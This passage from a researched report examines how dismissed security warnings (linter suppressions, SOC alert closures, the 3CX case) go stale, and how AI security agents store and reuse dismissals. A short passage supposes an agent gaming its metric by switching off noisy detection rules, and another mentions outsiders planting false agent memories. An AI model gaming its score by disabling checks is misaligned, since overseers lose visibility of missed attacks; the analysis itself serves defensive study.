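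Of 1,873 suppressions, 952 (50.8%) hid no warning. The paper calls these useless. In the paper's example, a comment suppresses the warning that the class name code_reader breaks Python's naming convention. Someone later renames the class CodeReader but leaves the comment in place. Other suppressions became useless when the checker changed. Pylint's developers renamed the check "broad-except" to "broad-exception-caught", and 99 comments with the old name stopped having any effect.

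All ten projects had useless suppressions, but the share ranged from 3 of 104 suppressions in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf. Some tools can report useless suppressions, including Pylint, where the option is off by default, and code editors that include JetBrains' *Redundant suppression* inspection.

A useless suppression no longer has a warning to suppress, so it isn't a stale record. But it shows that the person who changed the code didn't revisit the dismissal, and it can start suppressing warnings again.

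### When a suppression comes to hide more

Hu and colleagues looked for suppressions that had begun to hide more warnings by comparing the number each one hid across every pair of consecutive commits that affected its file. The automatic search found 63 cases. They discarded four in which someone had only split a long line, so that one old warning became several. In the remaining 59, existing suppressions came to hide at least 184 more warnings.

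The paper gives the total as 1,537 histories, which makes the rate 3.8%. Elsewhere it counts 2,146 histories for the same ten projects, which would make the rate 2.7%, and doesn't explain the difference. The 59 cases came from five of the ten projects, and 43 of them came from two, clusterfuzz and kedro.

| Scope of the suppression | Number in the newest versions | Of these, hid nothing | Cases that came to hide more |
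|---|---|---|---|
| File | 104 | 38 | 34 |
| Class | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Function | 61 | 29 | 1 |
| Block | 674 | 409 | 18 |
| Line | 1,027 | 473 | 4 |
| All | 1,873 | 952 | 59 |

Scope made a large difference. Suppressions for a whole file were about 6% of those in the newest versions but 58% of the cases that grew, while suppressions for a single line were 55% and 7%. The last column also includes some suppressions that developers later removed, but the contrast is far too large for that to explain it.

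#### Why the count is too low

The researchers call their figure an underestimate because they compared warning counts rather than the warnings themselves. Suppose a comment hides three warnings. A programmer fixes one of them and, in the same commit, writes new code that triggers another. The comment now hides a warning that nobody has seen, but the count is still three, so the method misses it. To catch such cases, the researchers would have had to follow each warning from version to version, which Li and Yang found so error-prone.

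The study also left out configuration files, which 26 of the 46 projects use to filter warnings. These filters apply to the entire code base, so they can cover more code than any comment in a file can. However, the paper calls its 59 cases only "potentially unintended", and some developers may well have wanted their suppressions to cover future code.

#### Two examples from the code

One of the paper's examples is a file of tests for a cleanup task. A comment on line 15 turns off Pylint's "protected-access" warning for the whole file. Python programmers begin a name with an underscore to mark it as internal to a class, and Pylint gives this warning when code outside the class uses that name. At first, the comment hid three warnings, all about the internal function `_get_predator_result_item`.

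A later version of the tests accessed a different internal object. For example, `self.issue.open` became `self.issue._monorail_issue.open`. Such changes produced 56 more warnings between lines 279 and 1680, and the comment on line 15 hid them all. The nearest was 264 lines below the comment, so a programmer working there would have seen no reminder on the screen that the check was off.

The paper infers that the developer didn't actively decide to suppress these warnings, which seems likely. It is less clear whether anyone would have minded, because tests often use internal parts of a program, and a comment at the top of a test file may be a deliberate policy for the whole file. Unintended suppression would matter far more if the comment turned off a security check, such as the one for command injection.

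The second example is closer to what happened to the web shop, because the suppressed line never changed. It defines the method `log_message`, and its comment turns off a warning about methods whose parameters differ from those of the parent-class method they override. The comment was useless at first, because the warning didn't apply. Then someone changed the parent class, 29 lines further up, from one in the module `BaseHTTPServer` to one in `http.server`. The warning now applied, and the old comment immediately hid it. Six of the 59 cases began this way, with a useless suppression.

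#### Who could have noticed

These cases are hard to notice because the hidden warning is usually far from the comment that hid it. Hu and colleagues measured this distance for 1,130 newly hidden warnings. Only 4% were within 10 lines of the comment, and 86% were more than 100 lines away. The paper doesn't reconcile the 1,130 with its "at least 184", so the percentages are more informative than the totals.

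In 36 of the 59 cases, one person added the suppression and a different person committed the code whose warnings it hid. The two commits were 231 days apart on average, and just over four years apart at most. A programmer who edits the file that much later and gets no warning has no particular reason to search it for old comments.

### What the hidden warnings were about

Most of the suppressed warnings were minor. Across the 46 Python projects, the largest group (35.5%) concerned conventions such as naming and code style, and another 18.4% concerned code that catches errors too broadly. Possible bugs and runtime errors accounted for 10.4%. Only 39 of the 7,357 suppressions, or 0.5%, concerned security. If the 184 newly hidden warnings had the same mix, about 19 would concern possible bugs or runtime errors and one would concern security. Hu and colleagues didn't check whether any hidden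 warning was a real defect.

Developers also suppress many warnings that they agree with. The researchers collected reasons for 206 suppressed warnings in Python projects from the code, its history and developers' replies. In 31% of cases, the tool had made a mistake. In 49%, the developers agreed with the warning but decided not to act, most often because they preferred their own coding conventions. Someone reading the code later can't tell these two kinds of suppression apart unless somebody has written down the reason.

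Liargkovas and colleagues found an even smaller share of false positives. They manually classified 368 suppressions from configuration files and 340 annotations. In their results table, false positives make up 5% of the first group and 4% of the second, although one passage in the paper gives 13%. Correct warnings that developers had left unfixed made up 27% and 34%. In the largest category, the code matched the pattern the tool was looking for, but some assumption behind the warning didn't hold. Other researchers might count many of these as false positives, which could explain much of the difference from the 31% in the Python projects.

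These unfixed warnings seem to be the closest published research comes to counting real defects behind suppressions. No study appears to have counted the vulnerabilities that suppressions or baselines hide. Researchers could do this by collecting vulnerabilities that later became public, going back to the version just before each fix, and running the project's own scanner with every suppression switched off. If the scanner flagged the vulnerable code, they could check whether a suppression had been hiding that warning.

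For now, the repositories are good evidence that the scope of a dismissal can grow without anyone noticing, especially when it covers a whole file. The rate at which dismissals become wrong is still unknown, and the 3.8% figure can't serve as λ in the formula for re-check intervals. It counts histories in which a suppression came to hide more warnings, and most of those warnings may have been harmless.

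### Dismissing a finding because it looks familiar

People also match new findings to old ones in their heads. For *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 practitioners who use static analysis for security. The researchers recruited about half of them from their own professional networks and don't claim that the group is representative. One interviewee, who works on software for law enforcement, described how a developer can dismiss a real problem out of habit because it resembles something they have seen before: "It seems familiar, but it may be new."

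This is much the same error the scanner makes when it compares findings only by type and title. In the thumbnail example, a reviewer who had seen a dozen harmless command-injection warnings under tools/ might not open the thirteenth. Nobody in the study measured how often this happens, so the remark is an experienced person's warning.

Ami, Moran and colleagues (2024) used the same remark on their poster about the study to illustrate the more general finding that practitioners mostly opposed letting developers decide for themselves what counts as a false positive. Some said developers misjudge the impact of a vulnerability, or have reasons to prefer the convenient answer. One interviewee remembered "extreme pressure" to get past the scanner's tests because the security team wouldn't otherwise approve the release.

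Most interviewees were nevertheless not very worried about what their tools missed and expected people to find it later in manual review. As the researchers point out, the same practitioners said they used the tools to make up for gaps in manual review. Suppressed warnings are a particular problem for this arrangement, because the tool may have found the problem and then left it out of the report the reviewer reads. Another interviewee, from a large company's research centre, said developers there overlook problems the tool misses, since nobody reports them or checks for them.

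One practitioner, who works on an open-source server, did want to check old dismissals. When interviewers asked what each participant would do about static analysis with unlimited resources, this person said they would have someone go through all of the scanner's false positives and confirm that they really were false. If the resources included experienced security researchers, the practitioner would have them analyse the code by hand, because the best vulnerability reports the project had received came from people rather than tools.

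## Security operations centres: alert logs, analysts and incidents

A security operations centre would find it harder than a software project to recheck its old false positives. Flagged code stays in the repository, but the traffic that triggers a network alert may be over within seconds, and the team can reassess it only from the logs it kept. Security teams also rarely share those logs with outsiders, so most of the evidence comes from one centre that did, from interviews and small experiments, and from accounts of break-ins that followed a warning.

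### Four years of alerts at one research centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research facility in Illinois with more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. The alerts date from April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap in late 2020. The team received about 134,700 alerts a day before the gap and about 25,000 a day afterwards, with rules tuned to raise fewer alerts.

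The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The researchers matched the first group to the centre's forensic reports on confirmed attacks. Failed attempts are alerts that an automatic system had blocked, excluding those that turned out to be harmless. For benign triggers, the researchers and two of the centre's analysts reviewed every category of alert and counted only clear cases, so the true share of benign triggers is probably higher than 49%.

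Even the 0.01% overstates how often attacks show up, because one break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks in that period produced 13 between them, about one alert in 1.1 million.

The centre confirmed 11 successful attacks over the four years, and in four of them the network monitor raised no related alert. Re-checking old dismissals would not have helped find these four, because no alerts from them had been dismissed. All four involved compromised user accounts, whose logins can look like ordinary work. The account owners noticed two of the attacks, and other people or tools found the other two. One of the four involved cryptocurrency mining, and the team then wrote a rule that caught a later case.

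Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data are biased. NCSA runs a partly open network that researchers all over the world use, which makes attacks harder to distinguish from normal use than they would be behind a company's firewall. The data also leave out alerts from software on individual machines. The exact percentages may therefore apply only to NCSA.

### Learning from past closures

If a model trained on the later part of this log called every alert harmless, it would be right 99.99% of the time and miss every attack. A much better model might catch 99% of the attack alerts and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. It would flag about 145,000 alerts, of which 1,103 would be real. People checking these flags would see about 130 false alarms for every real one, and might well learn to dismiss the flags too.

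Like a clean audit sample, a clean alert history cannot rule out a low rate of real attacks. A team that has closed one kind of alert 1,000 times without finding a real attack therefore has only a weak reason to stop looking. If the alerts were independent, those closures would rule out only attack rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That is nearly 40 times the average rate of attack alerts at NCSA. To show that the category was safer than average, the team would need about 39,000 clean closures, and more in practice, because alerts from one break-in arrive together.

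Before a team dismisses a whole category of alerts, it needs a reason as well as a count of past closures. "These alerts come from our own vulnerability scanner" is a better basis than a long run of closures, and someone can check later whether it's still true.

The labels are also unreliable. Yang and colleagues warn that the unknown alerts may include attacks that the team missed. If the team had closed all of them as harmless and one in 10,000 came from a missed attack, the log would contain 342 mislabelled attack alerts, compared with only 13 correctly labelled ones outside the one large break-in. Failed attack attempts are hard to label too. A model trained to treat them as malicious will raise more unnecessary alerts, while one trained to treat them as benign may treat password guessing as normal.

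### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

The benign triggers at NCSA had many causes. Security firms that the centre had hired to test its network set off 2.7 million alerts, and partner projects with websites on the centre's machines accounted for most of another 1.4 million. To recognise such cases, the researchers and analysts had to compile lists of harmless addresses, partly by hand, because the team hadn't documented all its exceptions. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a team member had set up to test the blocking system.

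Better records would have saved that work, but an exception tied to an address still applies after an attacker takes over the machine. In the large break-in, the attacker used a compromised server to scan other machines. If that server had been on a list of approved scanners, a filter based on the list would have hidden the alerts that exposed the attack.

Old evidence also disappears. To reduce the number of alerts, the monitor combined a scan of many machines into one alert and left out which machines the attacker scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify a target in only 52% of the 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, but the centre keeps those for only two years. A reviewer who reopened a scanning alert after three years might be unable to tell which machines it concerned.

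### How analysts decide

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners before interviewing the 21 described earlier. They recruited people through senior managers rather than at random, and most of the SOCs in the interviews were in Britain and in the security industry. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The "99%" in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate. The researchers concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers, so the figure doesn't mean that tools are wrong 99% of the time.

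The interviewees described similar routines for checking an alarm. Detection tools raise alerts, and a security information and event management (SIEM) system combines them with logs from other machines into an alarm. The analyst then asks, for instance, whether the activity is still going on and what was running on the server. They compare the answers with what they know about the network and the business.

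Alerts often lack the fact an analyst needs to judge them. One team was puzzled by a flood of network diagnostic traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. An analyst investigated a large connection to an outside company before finding that the customer had recently bought that company.

Analysts also learn to distrust whole tools. One interviewee could not have "high respect" for a product that didn't explain why it had raised an alarm. Another described a customer who sells a "drop table", presumably a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so each sale sets off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The analyst called the rule poor but said the team couldn't turn it off. A note saying "SQL injection alarms from this customer are furniture orders" would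 save work every day, but it could also lead its reader to dismiss a real attack on the shop's database.

### Rules that people switch off

Other teams do turn rules off. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 17 people who write or change network detection rules at nine organisations. Seven of the 17 worked at one company. All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, and one of them worked in incident response, where a missed attack means more work.

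One company's routine for testing new rules gives staff one-sided feedback. They run the rules on the traffic of some of their largest customers, and if a rule raises no alerts, they assume it is probably well written. This protects the SOC from a flood of alerts, but a rule with a mistake that stops it from ever matching anything would also pass.

Many organisations buy rules from vendors. If a bought rule is too noisy, the team can usually only switch it off, because the vendor's next update would undo any edit. A disabled rule is a stored dismissal with a very wide scope. It leaves less to re-check than a closed alert, because the tool no longer creates the findings. An audit that samples closed alerts can't find alerts that were never raised, so someone has to review the list of disabled rules separately. Six of the 17 interviewees wanted better documentation of rules, such as a change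 history.

Teams weigh the severity of a threat against the noise a rule creates. Some keep rules that rarely fire because the threat is severe, and one interviewee would accept a 50% false positive rate to catch clearly malicious behaviour early. Vermeer and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks went unnoticed because someone had disabled a rule.

### Laboratory experiments on false-alarm rates

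In an experiment, researchers know which alarms are real, so they can count misses. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked 52 volunteers recruited at a university to act as junior analysts. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time available. Participants decided whether to escalate it, using a guide with travel times and signs of harmless causes. One group had 25 false alarms out of 50, and the other had 43. No participant knew the false alarm rate or received feedback on their decisions. The researchers discarded one person's data, leaving 51 participants in the analysis.

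| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in real alarms caught was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm, because the second group saw only seven real alarms, so each miss lowered a person's score by 14 percentage points. The first group had the higher average (78%, against 69% for the second), but the second group had the higher median.

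Most of the fall from 80% to 33% comes from the second group's higher share of false alarms. The medians imply that the first group escalated about 21% of the false alarms it saw. If the second group had behaved the same way, about 39% of its escalations would have been real, given its 7 real and 43 false alarms. Both groups also made correct decisions about three-quarters of the time. The time taken is better evidence of a change in behaviour, since the second group took about 40% longer over the same number of alarms.

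Participants could return to earlier alarms and change their answers, but only four of the 52 did so, on 10 of 2,704 alarms. Participants had little reason to change their answers without new information, but evidently the option to reopen a decision isn't enough to make people use it.

Layman and Roden also summarise an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) that more closely resembles learning from past closures. One group trained on alarms of which 52% were real, and another on alarms of which 12% were real. Both then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen fewer threats in training caught fewer of them and raised more false alarms. If this group had only become more willing to dismiss alarms, it should have raised fewer false ones. It seems more likely that its members had seen too few threats to learn to recognise them.

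Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied malicious emails and, according to Layman and Roden, found a loss of detection only when 99% of the messages were harmless. NCSA's alerts were far more lopsided, with one attack alert in about 13,000. At the second group's pace of 21 seconds per alarm, a participant would work for 77 hours to see one. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) take a more favourable view of noise in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, a thesis on what appears to be the same experiment. Drawing partly on personal experience, they argue that analysts grow comfortable with high false-alarm rates because seeing normal activity helps abnormal activity stand out. An hour-long session is too short to settle whether this is right or to measure fatigue over months.

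### Why surveys of ignored alerts disagree

Widely quoted surveys give very different figures for the share of alerts that security teams ignore. One reason is that "ignore" can mean several things, even within a single team. At NCSA, an automatic system dealt with 45% of alerts without anyone handling them. Analysts could safely ignore the 49% that were benign triggers, some of which were also among that 45%. About 13,800 alerts a day remained for nine people, who can't have examined each one closely.

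The unit of counting matters as much. When Yang and colleagues counted each scanned machine separately, their total rose from 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million. Some of Alahmadi and colleagues' advisers distinguished alerts raised by individual tools from the alarms a SIEM system builds from them, and a survey that doesn't specify one or the other will mix the two. Estimates of how many alerts are real vary just as widely. One survey participant reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in 200.

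Another reason to give these figures little weight here is that "ignored" can describe both alerts that nobody opened and alerts that somebody examined and closed. Only the second kind leaves a verdict that can mislead a later reader.

### Three break-ins with earlier warnings

At Target in 2013, the detection system rated the malware alarm described earlier as high risk. It could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues, who rely on earlier reports, don't say whether someone in Minneapolis judged the alarm harmless or nobody reviewed it, and they mention no recorded dismissal. An expiry date on dismissals has no effect on an alert that never received a verdict. A rule that kept the case open until Minneapolis sent Bangalore a reason for closing it might have helped. Turning off automatic deletion was closer to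 a stored dismissal, since it was a standing decision not to act automatically on the tool's detections. Alahmadi and colleagues say most SOCs make the same choice because they fear that a false alarm will disrupt the business.

**NCSA, 2021.** In a large break-in at 3:42 one November morning, an attacker reached a server's database through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, and an analyst cut the server off at 7:11. About a month earlier, the attacker's address had scanned at least 175 of the centre's machines, including that server, on five different days and set off five alerts. Nothing in Yang and colleagues' account suggests that anyone recorded a verdict on these alerts. Ignoring them was understandable, since the automatic system blocked more than three million address scans in 20 months.

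A program could have linked the address to its earlier scans as soon as the address connected to the database. Reopening old alerts this way is easy, but it would often fail because about three-quarters of the attacking addresses in the study were active on only one day.

**3CX, 2023.** This case involved an explicit dismissal. Attackers had hidden malware in updates to the desktop app of 3CX, which makes internet telephone software. According to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, the malware collected information about the computer and passwords stored in browsers. A thread on the company's forum began on 22 March, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*. A customer was getting threat alerts about the app from the security product SentinelOne and asked whether others were getting alerts too. TechTarget reports that forum moderators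 appeared to attribute the alerts to an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later explained the decision in an email reprinted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). The company had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that tests files with scores of anti-malware engines. The result was clean, so 3CX "considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive". Galea added that such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps" (internet phone apps). The company checked again a few days later and got the same result. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* quotes Galea giving a different timeline, in which the company heard of the issue only on the evening of 29 March. He may have meant the detailed report that the security firm CrowdStrike provided that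 day.

3CX re-checked its dismissal with the same method, a VirusTotal scan, which mainly shows whether other engines already recognise a file. Running the app for an afternoon and watching it might not have revealed anything wrong either, because the malware delayed its next step. Elastic, another security company, found that it waited about seven days before fetching its next component, while MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives a delay of one to four weeks. CrowdStrike's more detailed outside investigation led 3CX to reverse its dismissal.

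ReversingLabs reports that by then, many organisations and the outside firms that manage their security had judged the warnings false and put the app on their lists of allowed software. When 3CX changed its verdict, these stored dismissals stayed in place until each customer removed them. If they had expired after 24 hours, as exceptions in Microsoft Sentinel do by default, customers would have had to renew them every day that week. Most would probably have done so while 3CX was blaming SentinelOne. Expiry would have helped after 29 March, when any forgotten exceptions would have lapsed.

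The scope of an exception also mattered. The Irish advisory lists two affected versions of the Windows app. An exception for one exact file covers only the version that someone examined, while an exception for "the 3CX app" covers every later update. A customer who had made the broader exception a year earlier, after a false alarm, would have had a correct record until the malicious update arrived.

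Security teams can't respond to 3CX's mistake by believing every alarm. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, wrote that the dismissal had delayed the response and probably harmed customers, but he noted that Microsoft Defender had wrongly flagged many Zoom links as malicious the same week. It might be better to reopen a dismissal when an unrelated product raises the same warning. 3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, with a notice in which staff promise to pass alerts on "to the company creating the alert". This spares customers a step, but the notice includes no promise that anyone will examine 3CX's own software.

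### What carries over to AI agents

At NCSA, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. An agent could shorten that delay by reading alerts all night without tiring, and it could read far more of them than analysts can. At the price per verdict that Du and colleagues report for code warnings, reading the 13,800 alerts left each day at NCSA would cost between about $15 and $1,650. Network alerts may need more context and so cost more.

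The habit of dismissing a whole category of alerts carries over to agents, and an agent's memory could make it more persistent. After one false alarm, an agent could save the line "Not unusual for VoIP apps" and then read it in every later session. Human analysts forget things or change jobs, so an alert may eventually reach someone who takes it seriously. That is less likely when every session loads the same note.

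The findings on rule tuning also apply to agents, but for a different reason. If a company judges an agent by how few alerts reach people, the agent can improve its score by switching off noisy rules, as Vermeer and colleagues' interviewees did. Attacks missed as a result won't lower the score unless someone finds them. An agent allowed to change detection rules could disable them faster than a human team, so it would be more important to log what it disabled and why.

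Agents may also have less local knowledge than analysts. The team with the unexplained diagnostic traffic could ask the network staff at the next desk, whereas an agent has only the records and tools it is given. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which people who couldn't verify alarms tended either to obey them all or to ignore them all. Those experiments don't show whether language models do the same, but an agent that reads "usually harmless" in a note and can't check it is in a similar position.

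## Security agents in use that remember dismissals

Several companies now sell agents that judge security findings and reuse what customers told them about earlier ones. Semgrep Memories are plain-English notes for the AI reviewer that works with Semgrep's code scanner. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, has a similar feature for its scanner, as Maring explains in *Reduce SAST false positives with agentic evaluation and Bits Memories*. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent judges alerts, including emails that staff report as phishing, and learns from analysts' corrections to its verdicts, though so far only for email.

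| | Semgrep Memories | Datadog Bits Memories | Microsoft's triage agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write a record | Administrators directly, others by explaining a dismissal | Customers who report false positives or add notes | Analysts with at least the agent's own permissions |
| Approval | An administrator activates other people's suggestions | None described | The analyst previews and saves the lesson, with no second person |
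| Scope | All projects or one, and all rules, one rule or one class of vulnerability | One rule, in all of the customer's repositories | Similar email alerts |
| How it reaches the model | As text alongside the finding | As evidence alongside the finding | As supporting evidence when an alert matches |
| Log of use | Every verdict that refers to a memory | An explanation with each verdict, but no log of memory use described | The agent's reasoning and actions, in an audit log |
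| Expiry | None described | None described | None described |

### Writing and removing a record

According to Semgrep's documentation, when an administrator dismisses a finding in Semgrep and explains why, the explanation can become an active memory immediately. Other users' explanations become active only after an administrator activates them, so a second person checks a developer's reasoning but not necessarily an administrator's. Semgrep's technical reference *Create Memory* shows that the software can also count how many existing verdicts a suggested memory would flip. An administrator can use this count to judge how much work the memory would save, but not whether it is true.

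According to the same reference, a memory includes its author, creation date, rule, repository and folder. A suggested memory also includes the original explanation and a link to the comment it came from. This is much more than the agent saved in the tools/ example, but there is no field for an expiry date, a last review or the version of the code that someone examined. The memory stays active until somebody deletes it.

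Microsoft's agent requires more care when an analyst writes a record. An analyst who changes a verdict gives a reason. The reason goes into an audit record and has no other effect unless the analyst chooses to use it to teach the agent. If so, a model rewrites the reason as a "lesson", which the analyst can read before saving. The software also checks whether the new feedback conflicts with earlier feedback on a similar email.

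The conflict check exposes contradictions that might otherwise go unnoticed, but it favours the older record. If an old lesson wrongly classes some kind of email as harmless, an analyst who has just seen an attack of that kind can't teach the agent the opposite without rewording the new feedback to avoid the conflict or getting the old lesson rejected. Only a Security Administrator can reject a lesson, though any analyst with the agent's permissions can add one. Lessons can also pile up because administrators have to manage them one at a time.

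Outsiders can also plant false memories, and security researchers have already seen attempts in practice. Limiting who can write records helps. GitHub's Copilot, for example, stores facts about a repository only in response to actions by people who have permission to change its code.

### What the agent sees and what happens next

Datadog's agent can search the whole repository for evidence about a finding, including evidence that contradicts a memory. In Maring's example, the scanner flags a function that fetches any web address it receives. The agent looks for code that calls this function and finds one caller that first checks the address against a list of permitted sites. The warning is probably a false positive if every caller does this, but it is real if any caller passes on a user's input unchecked.

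Maring calls the memories "evidence, not a suppression list". The agent is supposed to judge each finding afresh and rely on current evidence when it doesn't fit the earlier pattern. Experiments can test whether models do this when shown an earlier verdict.

Datadog's *AI-Enhanced Static Code Analysis* limits the repository search to injection-related rules, such as those for SQL and command injection. For other rules, a simpler filter uses the same customer notes but assesses only the code it is given. This filter is therefore more likely to accept a wrong note, because it has less evidence to check the note against.

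A Datadog note applies to one rule across all of the customer's repositories, which also causes a problem when teams have different standards. In Maring's example, one team may consider an address safe once it has passed a check against a central list of permitted sites, while another wants a check closer to the point of use. The first team's note will also influence verdicts on the second team's code, unless the note's wording limits where it applies.

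Whether anyone is likely to notice a mistaken dismissal depends on what happens to the finding afterward. Semgrep can hide a dismissed finding from developers or show it to them with an explanation, and security staff can find it in a separate list. If the model takes too long, the finding may stay open, according to Semgrep's *Why are some of my findings in Open status*, so a delay leads to extra work rather than a missed problem. Datadog customers can switch on a filter that hides likely false positives.

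Microsoft's agent goes further and closes the alerts it judges false, leaving the others open for an analyst. Analysts therefore get feedback only on the alerts it left open, unless they also open closed ones. All six of Microsoft's examples of well-written feedback describe what the agent should suspect, such as a file-sharing email from anyone but the company's authorised provider. Customers who follow these examples closely would mostly teach it to raise alarms, which analysts would then check.

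### What the stored notes claim

In Semgrep's May 2026 analysis of memories, the most common claim is that the flagged code never runs in production, and the second most common is that a framework or other shared component already protects it. Both claims, like those in three of the smaller groups, are about the code's surroundings, which can change while the flagged lines stay the same. The changes in the last column are invented examples.

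| Claim | Share of memories | A change that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The code never runs in production | 25.6% | A new deployment script includes the folder |
| A framework already protects it | 21.9% | A developer adds a page that bypasses the framework's check |
| The data come from a trusted service | 10.4% | The service starts to accept customers' files |
| Only staff or administrators can reach it | 6.9% | The company opens the page to business partners |
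| The code is archived | 4.4% | Another team puts it back into use |

These five groups make up about 69% of the memories. Some of the rest, such as claims that other code has already validated the input (8.2%), also depend on surroundings.

Semgrep shows one memory that classifies findings about missing authentication as false positives because all of an application's routes pass through a component that checks the user's login token. If a developer later adds a route that skips the component, the scanner's warning about missing authentication would be correct, but the model would still have an instruction in memory to dismiss it.

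Another memory labels payment keys starting with "sk_test_" as harmless test credentials. This one is safer because the flagged text contains the evidence. If a developer replaces the test key with a live one, the prefix changes and the memory no longer applies. Customers could first review the memories whose reasons don't appear in the code the model receives.

Semgrep counted memories, not the findings they dismiss, and it doesn't report checking whether the memories were true. The shares therefore show which claims customers write down most often, but not which are most often wrong or cause the most real problems to be dismissed.

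### Dismissals kept in the code

Pigweed, Google's open-source collection of software modules for small devices, keeps dismissals in the source code. When an AI scanner reports a vulnerability that a person can see is not real, Pigweed's *Handling false positives* tells developers to first try adding an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the reason for the dismissal is true.

In its example, a program divides by a number called `completed_`, and a scanner might warn that the number could be zero. The developer knows it never is, so they add an assertion that `completed_` is not zero, with a comment citing the bug report. An agent that reads the code later can see why the division is safe. If another developer's change lets the number reach zero, the assertion can fail during testing and expose the outdated assumption.

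This is a better record than a plain note because the program checks the reason whenever it runs that line. But the check catches a mistake only if a test or a real run produces the bad value, and some projects turn off the recommended kind of assertion in finished products. An agent may then still treat the line as proof of safety, even though the program no longer checks it.

Some reasons are too complicated or too resource-intensive to check this way, so developers write them in a comment between the markers `@security` and `@endsecurity`. Pigweed instructs its scanning agents to pay special attention to these comments. One of them addresses the risk that a program might use an object after releasing its memory. It explains that another component, the dispatcher, cancels all the relevant callbacks first. If someone rewrites the dispatcher, the comment can become false even though its own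 file hasn't changed. But anyone who edits the object's code will see the comment, and version control will show who wrote it and when.

If similar false positives keep appearing, developers add the pattern to the module's threat model, a document describing the attacks that matter for that module. This saves more work than a comment on one object, but it also covers more future findings, so it carries the same risk as a broad Semgrep memory.

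### Code reviewers and the laboratories' own agents

In Anthropic's security scanner, a dismissal lasts until a person reverses it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* explains that when a later scan reports a dismissed issue again, Claude matches it to the old finding, which stays closed. If a fixed issue returns, it normally appears as a new open finding. Treating the two differently is reasonable if dismissals stay correct, but a harmless finding can become dangerous, just as a fixed bug can return.

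The matching also keeps a dismissed issue closed once the software recognises it as the same issue, even if a later scan finds good evidence that it is now real. Anthropic says its scans vary by design, because the agent adapts its analysis to each run. A later scan might therefore find such evidence by following a new path through the code. Anyone reviewing the dismissal may also not know who made it. When Anthropic moved projects from an earlier version of the product, findings kept their status and notes but lost the name of the person who had dismissed them.

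OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, works from a threat model that describes where attackers could enter an application and which parts of it are trusted. OpenAI's *Codex Security* says that customers can read and edit this model, but it describes no list of stored dismissals and no expiry. Feedback can still affect later scans. *Codex Security now in research preview* says that when a customer changes how critical a finding is, the system can use the change to refine the threat model. A judgement about one finding could then become an assumption about the whole application, which would be harder to trace and undo than a single dismissal. Codex Security tries to reproduce each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment before reporting it, which should leave customers with fewer false positives to dismiss.

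Makers of other code-reviewing tools also let customers store dismissals:

- **Nethermind's AuditAgent** has exclusions that hide similar findings in all future scans of a repository. Nethermind's *Finding exclusions* warns customers not to overuse them and offers a thumbs-down button for doubtful cases, which doesn't hide anything later. But an excluded finding immediately stops counting toward the customer's security score, so anyone who wants a better score has a reason to choose the exclusion.
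- **Sourcery**, an AI code reviewer, lets users snooze a finding until a chosen date. According to Sourcery's *Triage a finding*, however, the finding stays snoozed until someone reverses it by hand. A user who sets a date and expects a reminder could easily leave it hidden for good.
- **GitHub's Copilot** has a code reviewer that checks a stored fact's code references before using it. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) promises that "stale or inaccurate context is never used". That is too strong, because a reference can still be correct when the relevant change is in another file.

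Unlike the other agents, Copilot lets stored facts expire after 28 days without use, but GitHub says the timer may restart when Copilot successfully checks and uses a fact. A dismissal that matches a warning in every weekly scan could therefore last indefinitely.

Elastic stores a different kind of record in its own security operations centre, one that lets its agents see where they previously got the same detection rule wrong. This should make them look more carefully, but someone has to find the mistake first.

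### The makers' case for lasting records

Semgrep makes the fullest argument for keeping dismissals. Its slogan is "Never triage the same issue twice", and it mainly argues that most teams could not review every finding even once. Semgrep's *How we built an AppSec AI that security researchers agree with* (2025) describes a hypothetical team with a backlog of 100,000 findings. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 25,000 hours, or about a year for three people working day and night. Without AI verdicts, even imperfect ones, such a team would often leave findings unreviewed.

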